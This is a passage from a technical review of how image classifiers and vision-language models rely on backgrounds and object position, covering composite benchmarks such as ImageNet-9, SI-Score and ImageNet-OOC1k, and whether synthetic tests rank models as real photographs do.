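### Normalisation, transformers and CLIP

Yung and colleagues used the same maps to compare network designs, including two methods of normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep them in a convenient range. BatchNorm uses averages over many training images, while GroupNorm uses averages from the image being processed.

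A ResNet-50 with GroupNorm recognised small objects more accurately than one with BatchNorm, which did better on objects that filled at least 40% of the picture. The GroupNorm network's accuracy also varied less with the object's position, and it seemed slightly less sensitive to rotation. Yung and colleagues consider GroupNorm the better compromise because objects in most scenes fill less than 40% of the view. But every object in the location test covered 20% of the picture, a size at which the GroupNorm network was already more accurate, and higher accuracy alone can reduce the variation between positions. Yung and colleagues also left open whether the differences persist in larger networks trained on more data.

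The vision transformer comparison avoided most of this problem by pairing each transformer with a convolutional network of similar ImageNet accuracy. The convolutional networks came from the BiT family and were pretrained on the same data as the transformers. The transformers kept much more of their accuracy when the object was near the edge of the picture. Elsewhere, they had a slight advantage at some positions and none at others.

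Yung and colleagues suggest that padding may be responsible. BiT networks surround the picture with zeros, so filters at the border work partly on blank values. The transformers have no such padding. However, an object centred on an edge is also about half outside the frame, so the transformers may instead be better at recognising parts of objects. The location set cannot separate the two explanations, because objects near the border are nearly always cut off.

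Yung and colleagues found no sign that a transformer's accuracy rises and falls as an object crosses the square patches into which the model divides the picture. They used a finer grid of 56 × 56 positions, which gives 4 × 4 positions per patch for a model with 14 × 14 patches. This is a weak test of whether patches matter, because an object covering 20% of the picture spans roughly 39 patches and the map averages over more than 1,000 combinations of object and background. Shifman and Weiss found that one-pixel shifts often changed which picture DINOv2 rated most similar, but such effects might not change an average like this.

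CLIP gave the least expected result. It had not trained on ImageNet's labels and chose the label whose text best matched the picture. Its location map was slightly flatter than that of an ordinary ResNet-50, although the ResNet-50 was over 10 points more accurate on ImageNet. Lower accuracy should make a map less flat, so the difference is probably real. The two models differ in both training data and training task, so it is unclear from this comparison which of these matters.

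All these comparisons assume that pasting affects both models about equally. Yung and colleagues prefer relative results partly because they expect absolute accuracy on composites to be less reliable. But if one design reacts more strongly to pasted outlines than the other, comparing the two does not remove the effect of pasting.

### ImageNet-9

SI-Score varies the object and averages over backgrounds, while ImageNet-9, which Xiao and colleagues released in 2020, keeps the object and varies the background. ImageNet-9 sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. It has 450 test photographs per class, each in eight versions.

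| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| ORIGINAL | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| ONLY-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| ONLY-BG-T | Covered with a strip of background, repeated | Unchanged |
| NO-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| ONLY-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| MIXED-SAME | Unchanged | From another picture of the same class |
| MIXED-RAND | Unchanged | From a picture of a random class |
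| MIXED-NEXT | Unchanged | From a picture of the next class in the list |

The main measure is the background gap, which is accuracy on MIXED-SAME minus accuracy on MIXED-RAND. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the gap mostly reflects how much accuracy depends on the background suiting the class.

The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for five trained only on the nine classes, using every ImageNet photograph of them. Networks with similar overall accuracy can have different gaps. EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 scored 77.2% and 77.6% on ImageNet, but their gaps were 11.9 and 6.0 points.

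The next table shows a ResNet-50's results after different kinds of training. "Nine classes, small" is the ORIGINAL training set of about 45,000 photographs, and "large" has about four times as many. The last column gives accuracy on ONLY-BG-T, where random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Training pictures | ORIGINAL | MIXED-SAME | MIXED-RAND | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 17.8% |
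| Nine classes, large | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 43.6% |
| Nine classes, small | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 40.5% |
| MIXED-RAND | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 14.6% |
| ONLY-FG | 54.6% | 47.6% | 35.9% | 22.6% |

A larger gap does not always mean more mistakes on misleading backgrounds. The two networks in the first two rows did almost equally well on random backgrounds, but the one trained on nine classes had the larger gap because it gained more from a background of the right class.

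Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why training on all of ImageNet reduces the gap. They suspected that it forces a network to tell apart similar categories, such as dog breeds, where the background helps little. But when they trained on the same pictures sorted into 144 narrow categories instead of nine broad ones, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Using more pictures of the nine broad categories made no noticeable difference.

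### Training on random backgrounds, as a test

The network in the MIXED-RAND row was trained on images whose backgrounds carried no information. The gap disappears, and the network does little better than guessing when it sees only the background. It scores about 18 points higher on random backgrounds than the network trained on the small set of original photographs. On ordinary photographs it scores almost 13 points lower, because it has learned to ignore the background, which is a useful clue there.

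The network trained on the large set of ordinary photographs still scored higher on random backgrounds than the one trained on randomised backgrounds, at 75.6% against 71.5%. It relied on the background, but it also recognised the objects better. Additional photographs may therefore improve accuracy in unusual places more than randomised backgrounds do, though a fair comparison would need a randomised set of the same size.

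A network trained on objects against black backgrounds scored only 35.9% on random backgrounds, well below the network trained on ordinary photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues saw the same weakness in their network trained on birds against grey backgrounds.

### How often the background decides the answer

Xiao and colleagues also counted the individual photographs for which a network needed the background, meaning that it recognised the original but failed on the MIXED-RAND version. For the network trained on the small set of originals, this was about 35% of the test photographs. In about 3%, the original background misled the network, which recognised the object on a random background but gave the original the background's class.

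The 35% figure overestimates reliance on backgrounds. The same network's accuracy fell by 12 points between the original photographs and MIXED-SAME, where the background still came from the object's class. Pasting, or some mismatch between the object and its new scene, therefore caused some of the failures.

The researchers then searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes predict the background's class instead of the object's. The 2021 conference version rounds this to "up to 88%". The most misleading insect background made the model classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

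A search of this kind should produce a high figure. If each of 1,000 backgrounds had an independent 0.2% chance of fooling the network on a given object, at least one would succeed for 86% of objects. The 87.5% figure shows that a misleading background usually exists, but the gap of 6 to 22 points is a better guide to what happens on average. The 52% figure is more worrying than either because it comes from one background used with many objects.

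More accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, and they also lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. Xiao and colleagues concluded that progress on ImageNet had not come only from better use of backgrounds. The networks they tested are now old, but later work has tested newer designs.

### Moving the background away by degrees

MIXED-RAND treats all wrong backgrounds alike, whether a fish appears on a coral reef or in an office. In November 2026, Bersch and colleagues replaced this split between right and wrong backgrounds with a scale. Their benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, ranks the object categories by their distance from whatever was originally in the background.

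The distance comes from the output layers of ten classifiers. Each category has a list of weights there, and categories that a classifier treats similarly have weights that point in similar directions. If u and v are the weight lists of two categories, scaled to length 1, the distance is

D = 1 − u · v.

Bersch and colleagues put the ten sets of distances on a common scale and averaged them. Then they tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. Every model was less accurate at the 25 most distant ranks than at the 25 closest, by between 9 and 19 percentage points. The odds of a right answer fell gradually, by about 4% for every 100 ranks.

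A simplified calculation suggests why this measure of distance works. Suppose the background adds c·v to the representation, where v belongs to the category that originally stood in the scene. That category's score rises by c, while the score of the pasted object's category rises by c(u · v), which equals c(1 − D). The background's category therefore gains cD over the object's, an advantage proportional to the distance. Real backgrounds have more complicated effects, but the calculation shows that a related background can support the right answer, just as an unrelated one can oppose it.

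This approach may also be circular, since the researchers used classifiers to define a distance that predicts classifiers' errors. They checked for this in several ways. Models from families that had not contributed to the distance lost 13.3 points on average, compared with 15.4 for those from families that had. The decline also appeared when they built the distance from a linear readout on DINOv2, which was trained without labels. But the readout had to learn ImageNet's categories, so this check is not completely independent.

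Other definitions of distance gave different curves. When Bersch and colleagues used DINOv2 to measure how similar example pictures of two categories were, accuracy fell and then rose, ending about 2 points above where it started. Counting the steps between categories in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, also produced a U-shaped curve. Accuracy declines steadily with distance only when distance is defined as how differently classifiers treat two categories. The paper calls this semantic distance, but a person's sense of which things belong together might give another curve.

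Not every background followed the average. Accuracy fell with distance or stayed level for 184 of the 260 backgrounds and rose for the other 76. Strong declines were more common with natural scenes, and increases with places such as rooms and roads. Networks may associate natural scenes with a narrower range of objects, but the researchers have not tested this.

The backgrounds also affected which mistakes the models made. When a model misclassified a scene with its object removed, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 categories closest to the missing object's category, compared with about 3% expected by chance.

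### Found but lost

A wrong answer on a composite can mean that the model never detected the object, or that it did but still gave a different answer. Bersch and colleagues tried to separate these cases in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides the picture into 196 patches. The model collects information from the patches in a separate summary slot and computes its answer from that slot.

The researchers applied the model's output layer to each patch as well as to the summary, a technique known as the logit lens. This shows which category the model would predict from each patch. On 75,000 composites, they looked for cases they call "found-but-lost", where the model's answer was wrong even though the prediction from many patches was the object's category.

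In such cases, the patches and the summary both moved towards the object's category until the second-to-last block of layers. In the last block, the patches moved further towards it while the summary moved away, and the summary's closeness to the object's category fell from about 48% to 23%. The right category was among the model's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases, typically in second place. When few patches had detected the object, the right category was in the top five only 37% of the time.

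To test whether the lost information was usable, the researchers wrote a rule that sometimes replaces the model's first answer with its second. It does so when the two scores are close, the two categories are not too similar, and the patches favouring the second answer are more tightly clustered than those favouring the first. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost cases and made 456 right answers wrong. Including other corrections, accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

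The researchers chose the rule's settings using the same 75,000 composites, so the 5.7-point gain probably overstates how much the rule would help on new ones. With the same settings, the rule also raised accuracy in the other vision transformers they tested, including one that averages its patches instead of using a summary slot.

Most of the decline with distance came from cases in which few patches detected the object. The number of found-but-lost cases changed only modestly as backgrounds became more distant. Like other readouts, the logit lens may also find the answer in patches that do not influence the model's output, as in Huang and Chang's counting models. Bersch and colleagues accept that they have not shown what causes the failure, and they did not run this analysis on convolutional networks.

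### Hard backgrounds that stay hard

Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for one network and one object at a time. A background that causes errors in one network might not cause them in another. Li, also in November 2026, asked whether a single set of difficult combinations stays difficult for classifiers and photographs not used to choose it.

A pairing assigns a different kind of background to each of Li's eight kinds of object, such as grass for cats, and there are 40,320 possible pairings. Li divided 40 ImageNet classifiers into two groups of 20 with similar accuracy and used the first group to find the hardest pairing, the one on which those classifiers did worst. Li then tested the second group on that pairing and 200 random ones, using composites made from 1,600 new photographs.

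On the new photographs, the average accuracy of the 14 classifiers that passed Li's compositing check fell from 50.3% on the random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest pairing. The lower bound on this 6.6-point loss was 4.2 points, above the 3 points that Li had set in advance as the smallest loss worth counting.

Li needed new photographs to measure the loss because the worst of 40,320 pairings will look bad partly by chance on the photographs used to choose it. On those photographs, the loss was 7.4 points, but the lower bound was only 1.3 points after Li allowed for the search. On a third set of photographs, drawn later, the loss was 7.1 points against the random pairings.

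Most of the effect came from two combinations. The table shows how far accuracy for each object fell below its average on the random pairings.

| Object | Background in the hardest pairing | Loss on new photographs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Building | 22.9 |
| Truck | Sea | 13.9 |
| Bus | Concrete wall | 6.9 |
| Cat | Grass | 6.4 |
| Horse | Snow | 2.6 |
| Dog | Sky | 1.3 |
| Train | Tree | 0.2 |
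| Car | Clouds | −1.8 |

Airplanes and trucks account for about 70% of the total. When Li removed these two objects and their backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by about 3 points, with a lower bound under 1 point. The finding therefore mainly concerns airplanes and trucks and gives little support to the idea that unusual backgrounds are equally hard for every object.

Accuracy depended on the background far more for airplanes than for dogs. Compared with plain grey backgrounds, the classifiers that chose the pairing lost about 4 to 6 points on airplanes against sky or clouds, but 27 to 51 points against the other six backgrounds. For dogs, no background changed accuracy by more than about 2 points. One explanation is that airplanes in training photographs usually have sky behind them, while dogs appear almost anywhere. However, the rarity of a pairing cannot fully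 explain the losses. In COCO, the collection Li used, 37% of the photographs with airplanes also show a building, while only 2% of those with trucks show the sea.

Choosing backgrounds by kind carried over to new photographs better than choosing particular pictures. Li also matched individual objects with individual backgrounds to make the first set as hard as possible, then applied the same list of matches, by position, to the new photographs. This lowered accuracy by 3.7 points less than the hardest pairing did. Searching 200 random pairings worked almost as well as searching all 40,320. Across all 20 classifiers, the hardest of the 200 lowered accuracy by 5.3 points and the hardest of the 40,320 lowered it by 6.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

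Classifiers that did worse on ImageNet generally lost more, as Xiao and colleagues had found six years earlier. Fifteen classifiers trained only on ImageNet lost an average of 7.2 points, and five trained on additional data lost 4.6. The hardest pairing barely changed the ranking. On the new photographs, 79 pairs of classifiers had a clear leader across all combinations, and the hardest pairing clearly reversed none of these leads. A fixed set of hard composites therefore adds information about how much each classifier loses, but little about which one is best.

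### CLIP on redrawn backgrounds

CLIP did comparatively well when objects moved in SI-Score. It had more trouble with new backgrounds in COVAR, a November 2025 benchmark for models like CLIP. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) describe in *Concept Regions Matter* how they built it. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to put every object into 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then changed the size, viewpoint, position or orientation, which produced 396,000 images in total.

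CLIP ViT-B/16 was 23.8 points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing in some categories to more than 50 points in others. The table shows results for three of the 18 models. The last two columns give the share of errors that Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the background.

| Model | New backgrounds | Object also shifted | Viewpoint also changed | Scale also changed | Background errors, new backgrounds | Background errors, scale changed |
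|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 26.1% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 56.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 17.1% | 30.1% |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B data | 65.2% | 65.5% | 36.7% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |

Shifting the object made almost no difference, which fits CLIP's fairly flat map in SI-Score. Changing the viewpoint or the scale lowered accuracy the most. A new viewpoint was harder than a new scale for 12 of the 18 models, and even the most accurate model lost 28.5 points when the viewpoint changed.

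To find the source of an error, Agarwal and colleagues group image patches with similar representations and stop the model from using one group at a time. They judge a group more important the more its removal weakens the match between the picture and the chosen label. They then check whether the important groups lie on the object or the background. When the object's scale changed, the background's share of the errors roughly doubled in most models, presumably because a small object provides less evidence.

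Larger models were more accurate, but the background caused a similar share of their errors. Patch size seemed to matter more. When the scale changed, the background caused 51% of the errors in a model with patches 32 pixels wide, compared with 31% in a model trained on the same data with patches 16 pixels wide.

On the new backgrounds, CLIP ViT-B/16 was wrong about 48% of the time, and 15.6% of those errors came from the background. These background errors affected about 7 or 8 pictures in 100, so they can explain at most a third of the 23.8-point loss. Another 44% of the errors were confusions between categories that look alike, such as two species of ape.

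The remaining loss has at least two possible sources. The editing model redraws the picture and may alter the object. COVAR has no equivalent of MIXED-SAME to measure this, and recomposing pictures lowered the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' ResNet-50 by 14 points even when the backgrounds came from the right class. The attribution method may also miss some of the background's influence, because it looks for regions that support the wrong answer. A background that supports no particular label can still cause an error if it weakens the evidence from the object enough for a similar category to score higher.

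## How far the results carry over to real photographs and large models

CLIP's trouble with redrawn backgrounds matters to a developer only if the same model would also fail on real photographs. Speicher and colleagues knowingly chose control over realism, and they report similar trends on ordinary photographs. But those photographs came from CIFAR and were also 32 pixels wide, and the networks were again trained from scratch. Applying the results to a model in use would require showing that they hold for real scenes as well as composites, and for large pretrained networks as well as small ones.

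### Factors the maker left out

A composite test can only find a dependence that its maker looked for. SI-Score moves, turns and resizes objects, so it would not expose a classifier that depends on writing in the picture. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) measured how far 18 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, relied on the surrounding scene and on pasted text. The Spearman correlation between the two, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.76 to 0.20. A model's result for one cue was thus a poor guide to its result for the other.

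Assigning backgrounds at random helps with part of this problem, because it keeps factors the maker never considered, such as shadows, from biasing the measured effect of position. The dataset still cannot show whether shadows themselves matter, and neither can an ordinary collection of photographs, but someone who suspects they do can build a new composite set that varies them.

Cut-outs are flat, so composites also leave out changes in viewpoint and pose. The elastic distortion in Transforms-2D ripples the pixels but cannot bend a limb. Training on flat edits did give Ericsson and Gouk's networks some invariance to real changes in viewpoint and lighting, which partly answers this objection.

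### Small networks and strange pictures

Networks trained on Waterbirds relied heavily on the background. When Mohammad and Younis tested ten pretrained models, including CLIP, on images with swapped backgrounds, accuracy barely changed. These results are compatible because the earlier networks had learned a link between bird type and background that researchers built into the training set, while the pretrained models had learned about birds from other data.

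The general lesson, that a network trained on lopsided data may use the lopsidedness, carries over better than the numbers do. Finding out whether a large model has learned a particular link from its own training data still requires testing that model. Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, several of them large, and all did worse on distant backgrounds.

Unfamiliarity can also cause errors on composites, even in a network that doesn't rely on the background, as with the network that had learned its birds against plain grey. Paste controls remove much of the effect of cutting and blending, but an object in an unusual setting, such as an elephant in a kitchen, is still unfamiliar.

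A model's wrong answers help to show whether it fails because the pictures are odd or because it relies on the background. If oddness were the whole explanation, the errors should scatter over many categories. If the model relies on the background, they should lean towards things that belong there, as when one insect background made Xiao and colleagues' network call half of the other objects insects. The distinction doesn't matter for measuring how often a model fails in unusual places, but it matters for repairing the model, because breaking the link between background and label may do little for a network that is just unused to such pictures.

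### When the background is good evidence

Suppose an animal seen through haze looks equally like a cow or a camel, and nine in ten such animals in deserts are camels. A classifier that takes the desert into account is right 90% of the time, and one that ignores it is right 50%. Randomised composites penalise the first classifier for using background information that makes it more accurate on real photographs.

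Whether the habit pays depends on how often the background misleads. Say model A is wrong on 5% of pictures with a helpful background and 35% of those with a misleading one, while model B is wrong on 10% and 12%. If a share d of the pictures mislead, the error rates in percent are

A: 5 + 30d  
B: 10 + 2d.

They are equal at d = 5/28, or about 18%. Below that, the model that relies more on the background is the better choice.

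Mohammad and Younis counted how often questions about whether an object is present are misleading. They call a question misleading if the object is absent but at least two objects that usually appear with it are there, such as a plate and a knife without a fork. Of the questions that people had written about photographs, 6.7% were misleading, compared with about 2% of questions about random objects. Model A would do better than model B on both sets. A building inspector who checks for missing safety equipment would encounter many more misleading scenes, and might be better off with model B.

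### Staged photographs

Staging the photographs is one way to keep control without pasting. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) recruited people online to photograph objects in their own homes. Participants followed random instructions for each object's rotation, its background and the camera's viewpoint. The test set has 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet. Six ImageNet classifiers released between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on the shared classes than on ImageNet, although most of the objects were centred and fully visible.

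Staging cannot reproduce the same chair, pixel for pixel, in hundreds of rooms, so the comparison is between different photographs of different chairs. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the three randomised factors and every other difference between home snapshots and ImageNet pictures.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) describes an attempt to remove the background by cropping each picture to the object. Accuracy rose by roughly 20 to 30 points, and for bananas from 27% to 70%, but the models still did clearly worse than on ImageNet. Cropping also makes the object larger, so not all of the gain comes from removing the background.

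The 2019 figure no longer describes the best models. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025), trained on 5.4 billion images paired with text, scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 88.2% on the ObjectNet classes that ImageNet shares. The ObjectNet score covers far fewer classes, which may raise it. But the smallest model in the same family scored 78.4% on ImageNet and only 71.9% on ObjectNet, a gap that the largest model no longer shows. Background and position effects measured on networks from 2019 or 2020 may also have shrunk, and need to be measured again before they are applied to current models.

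### Rendered scenes

With computer graphics, researchers can again make two pictures that differ in only one respect, and the objects can be three-dimensional. *PUG* (2023) describes several datasets made with Unreal Engine, the software behind many video games. One of them combines 70 animals with 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles in every possible way, for a total of 215,040 pictures.

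Unlike Transforms-2D, it includes a test on new backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds scored over 99% on its training pictures and 80% on pictures with the 14 backgrounds left out of training. Accuracy on new backgrounds was much lower with only 30 training backgrounds.

A second dataset has 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes and varies one factor at a time. The table shows the accuracy of four of the 11 models tested. "Light" means the strength of the light, not its direction.

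| Model | ImageNet photographs | Camera yaw (turned sideways) | Camera roll (tilted) | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 38.1% | 26.9% | 29.5% | 13.6% |
| Swin | 83.6% | 56.0% | 41.8% | 42.0% | 19.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 45.6% | 37.4% | 30.9% | 6.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 52.3% | 35.7% | 33.0% | 4.3% |

CLIP did 9 points worse than ResNet-50 on photographs but 14 points better when the camera turned. Across all 11 models, ImageNet accuracy had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy on the rendered pictures. The rendered test may measure something ImageNet misses, or some models may handle video-game graphics better. The figures cannot rule out the second explanation because they cover only altered scenes, with no matching scores for unaltered ones. Eleven models may also be too few to detect a moderate correlation.

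Light had the largest effect in every row, and flat composites imitate it only crudely. Rendering also has limits, because each new class needs 3D models and weather such as snow is hard to simulate convincingly.

### Generated images

Image generators can produce scenes with snow without anyone having to model the objects first. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated pictures of dog breeds, pairing backgrounds with particular breeds in training and with different breeds in testing. In the harder versions, groups of breeds share groups of backgrounds. None of the methods they tried for reducing reliance on the background got a pretrained ResNet-50 above 70% accuracy on the hardest version.

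Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) made the change gradual in *CNS-Bench*. For each class and kind of change, they trained a small add-on to the generator's weights and varied its strength, so that the same scene goes from a dusting of snow to heavy cover. They could then record a failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier gets a picture wrong. They tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 kinds of change at five strengths. The ranking depended on both the kind and the strength, so the best classifier at one strength may not be the best at another.

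It is less certain what object a generated image shows. At high strength the generator may turn a dog into something that is no longer a dog, and a classifier is then right not to answer "dog". Filtering out such pictures can bias the result. On images that people had checked, a filter based on CLIP caught 90% of the bad ones but also discarded 36% of the good ones. Many of those good images were just hard to classify, so removing them made a ResNet-50 look more robust than it was. Dünkel and colleagues' own filter caught 88% of the bad images and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. Composites mostly avoid this problem because the object's pixels come from a photograph that somebody has already labelled.

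### Do artificial tests rank models correctly?

None of these methods shows whether the scores predict anything about real pictures. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) sets a reasonable minimum requirement that models rank in the same order on artificial images as on real ones, even if their scores differ.

Two small comparisons found that models scored lower on synthetic pictures than on real ones but ranked in the same order. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) tested four models on finding road debris in drone pictures. Google's Gemini came first in all 10,000 resamplings of each set, but the lower places were less secure. When the researchers cut the synthetic set from 200 pictures to 76, the full order matched the real one in only 71% of draws. The models also made different kinds of error on the two sets. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in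 Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) compared 50 synthetic street scenes with 50 photographs. But four models would fall into the same order by chance once in 24 times, and almost any test can identify a clear leader.

Li's composites also rank classifiers in roughly the same order as ImageNet does. Among the 14 classifiers that passed the compositing check on new photographs, ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on composites had a correlation of 0.87 over all combinations of object and background and 0.93 on the hardest pairing, after a transformation that spreads out the high scores. This doesn't show that real aeroplanes in front of real buildings cause the same losses in accuracy, and Li explicitly leaves natural photographs outside the claim.

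*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares artificial changes with their real counterparts. The researchers tested models that label every pixel of a street scene on artificially degraded pictures and on photographs taken in bad weather and at night. The models had been trained in one set of conditions.

| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation across models |
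|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The artificial snow looks unlike real snow, yet it predicted performance best. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog less well than artificial frost did. Visual resemblance is therefore a poor guide to which artificial test will work. Part of every correlation comes from some models being better at everything, so even the low figures for fog and night overstate how well the artificial tests predict performance in those conditions.

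The clearest negative result comes from *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024), which compared published results for 22 repair methods tested on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining ranked first on Waterbirds but second-worst on NICO++, a set of real photographs sorted by context. Across all the methods, scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

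Bell and colleagues' explanation is that the datasets pose different problems. They train one network normally and another with extra weight on the rare combinations, then compare how probable each network makes the right labels in the worst group:

K = log (probability under the reweighted network / probability under the normal one).

A high K means the task is hard mainly because of the spurious cue. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting made results worse. The same methods tended to work on Waterbirds and on datasets with a similar K, and this pattern was as strong for Waterbirds as for any of the 11 datasets. Bell and colleagues advise developers to measure K on their own data and trust the benchmark whose K is closest.

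The version of ImageNet-9 in their comparison failed all three checks. An ordinarily trained network did about equally well on every group, the repair methods all got similar scores, and agreement with other datasets was unrelated to K. This version is therefore poorly suited to comparing repair methods. These failures don't affect the background gap, which Xiao and colleagues measured by swapping backgrounds.

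### Predicting failures from measured reliance

Mohammad and Younis went furthest in testing whether reliance measured on edited pictures predicts which models fail on other pictures. They tested 40 models with questions such as "is there a fork?".

To measure reliance on the scene, they took 100 photographs from COCO, erased an object, filled the hole and left the object's usual companions in place. A model that still reports a fork has made an error. Since some models say yes to almost anything, the researchers also asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture, and subtracted:

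reliance = error rate for the erased object − error rate for the unrelated object.

To test the effect of writing, they pasted the name of an absent object onto the picture. As a control, they used the same kind of label with the name of an object in the picture.

After the object was erased, a detector still found it in 20 of the 100 pictures, perhaps because of a leftover shadow. Without those pictures, average reliance fell from 0.27 to 0.23, but the models' ranking barely changed. In a placebo test on two models, filling in patches of empty background changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object.

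The next table compares how well two measures ranked the models by their failures on other pictures. The measures are reliance and a simpler one, a model's tendency to answer yes when asked about absent objects. The method was designed without using the nine "new" models.

| Failure | Models | Reliance | Readiness to say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled by handwritten stickers | 30 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
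| Misled by handwritten stickers | 9 new | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Reports absent objects in unedited COCO photographs | 18 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Reports absent objects in web pictures chosen to mislead | 30 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Reports absent objects in web pictures chosen to mislead | 9 new | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The sticker result comes closest to testing pasting itself. Models' reactions to words pasted by a program predicted their reactions to real stickers on real objects, and the researchers had fixed their predictions for the new models in advance. The estimate is rough because it rests on nine models (95% interval 0.58 to 1.00), but even a correlation of 0.58 would be useful. On the web pictures, a model's readiness to say yes was a better predictor than its reliance, and among the nine new models, adding reliance did not improve the prediction.

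The cue has to match closely for the results to carry over. When the pasted text was a sentence denying that a visible object was there, models' reliance on it had a correlation of −0.50 with the effect of stickers. The form of the question also mattered, since reliance measured with yes/no questions did not predict which models relied on stickers when naming objects in free-form answers.

Mohammad and Younis then used reliance to choose a model for new photographs without running any of the candidates on them. Their score is

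predicted error = error on ordinary questions + reliance × share of misleading questions.

A separate detector estimates the share from the new pictures, after calibration on 650 to 1,200 labelled questions. A test with predictions registered in advance used 21 candidate models, and 80% of its questions were misleading. The table gives the error of the model each rule chose, and of the best candidate on each test set.

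| Source of photographs | Ordinary error alone | With reliance added | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects365 | 29.3% | 17.6% | 17.1% |
| OpenImages | 31.5% | 19.9% | 18.8% |
| COCO | 6.6% | 6.4% | 4.2% |

The prediction held for the first two collections but failed for COCO, even though reliance was measured on COCO pictures. In every collection, the rule based on ordinary error chose InternVL3-14B, and the rule that also counted reliance chose Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On COCO's misleading questions, InternVL3-14B was wrong only about 4 percentage points more often than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with about 16 points in the other collections. It was also wrong about 16 points less often on questions about objects that were present. With 80% misleading questions and 20% questions about present objects, InternVL3-14B loses 0.8 × 4 ≈ 3 points and gains 0.2 × 16 ≈ 3, so the two models tie. Nearly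 all the candidate models did well on COCO's misleading questions, and nobody has established why.

The score also overestimated how often models fail, predicting an average error of 35% on the new COCO pictures when the actual figure was 8%. Edited pictures were usable here for ranking models but not for estimating their error rates, much as the synthetic drone pictures preserved the ranking but not the scores.

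On Objects365 and OpenImages, a simpler rule would have done as well as the reliance score. That rule picks the model that least often reports absent objects on the hardest part of POPE, an existing test of this kind of mistake, and it also picks Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The reliance score did better across a wider range of 78 test sets, where its choices were on average 2.2 points worse than the best candidate, compared with 4.4 for the simpler rule. On ordinary questions about the new photographs, where hardly any mislead, the score had a slight tendency to rank worse models higher.

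The experiments cover only whether objects are present, not their colour, number or position. All 40 models have open weights, and the largest of the 30 main candidates has 14 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to the much stronger closed models that most people use.
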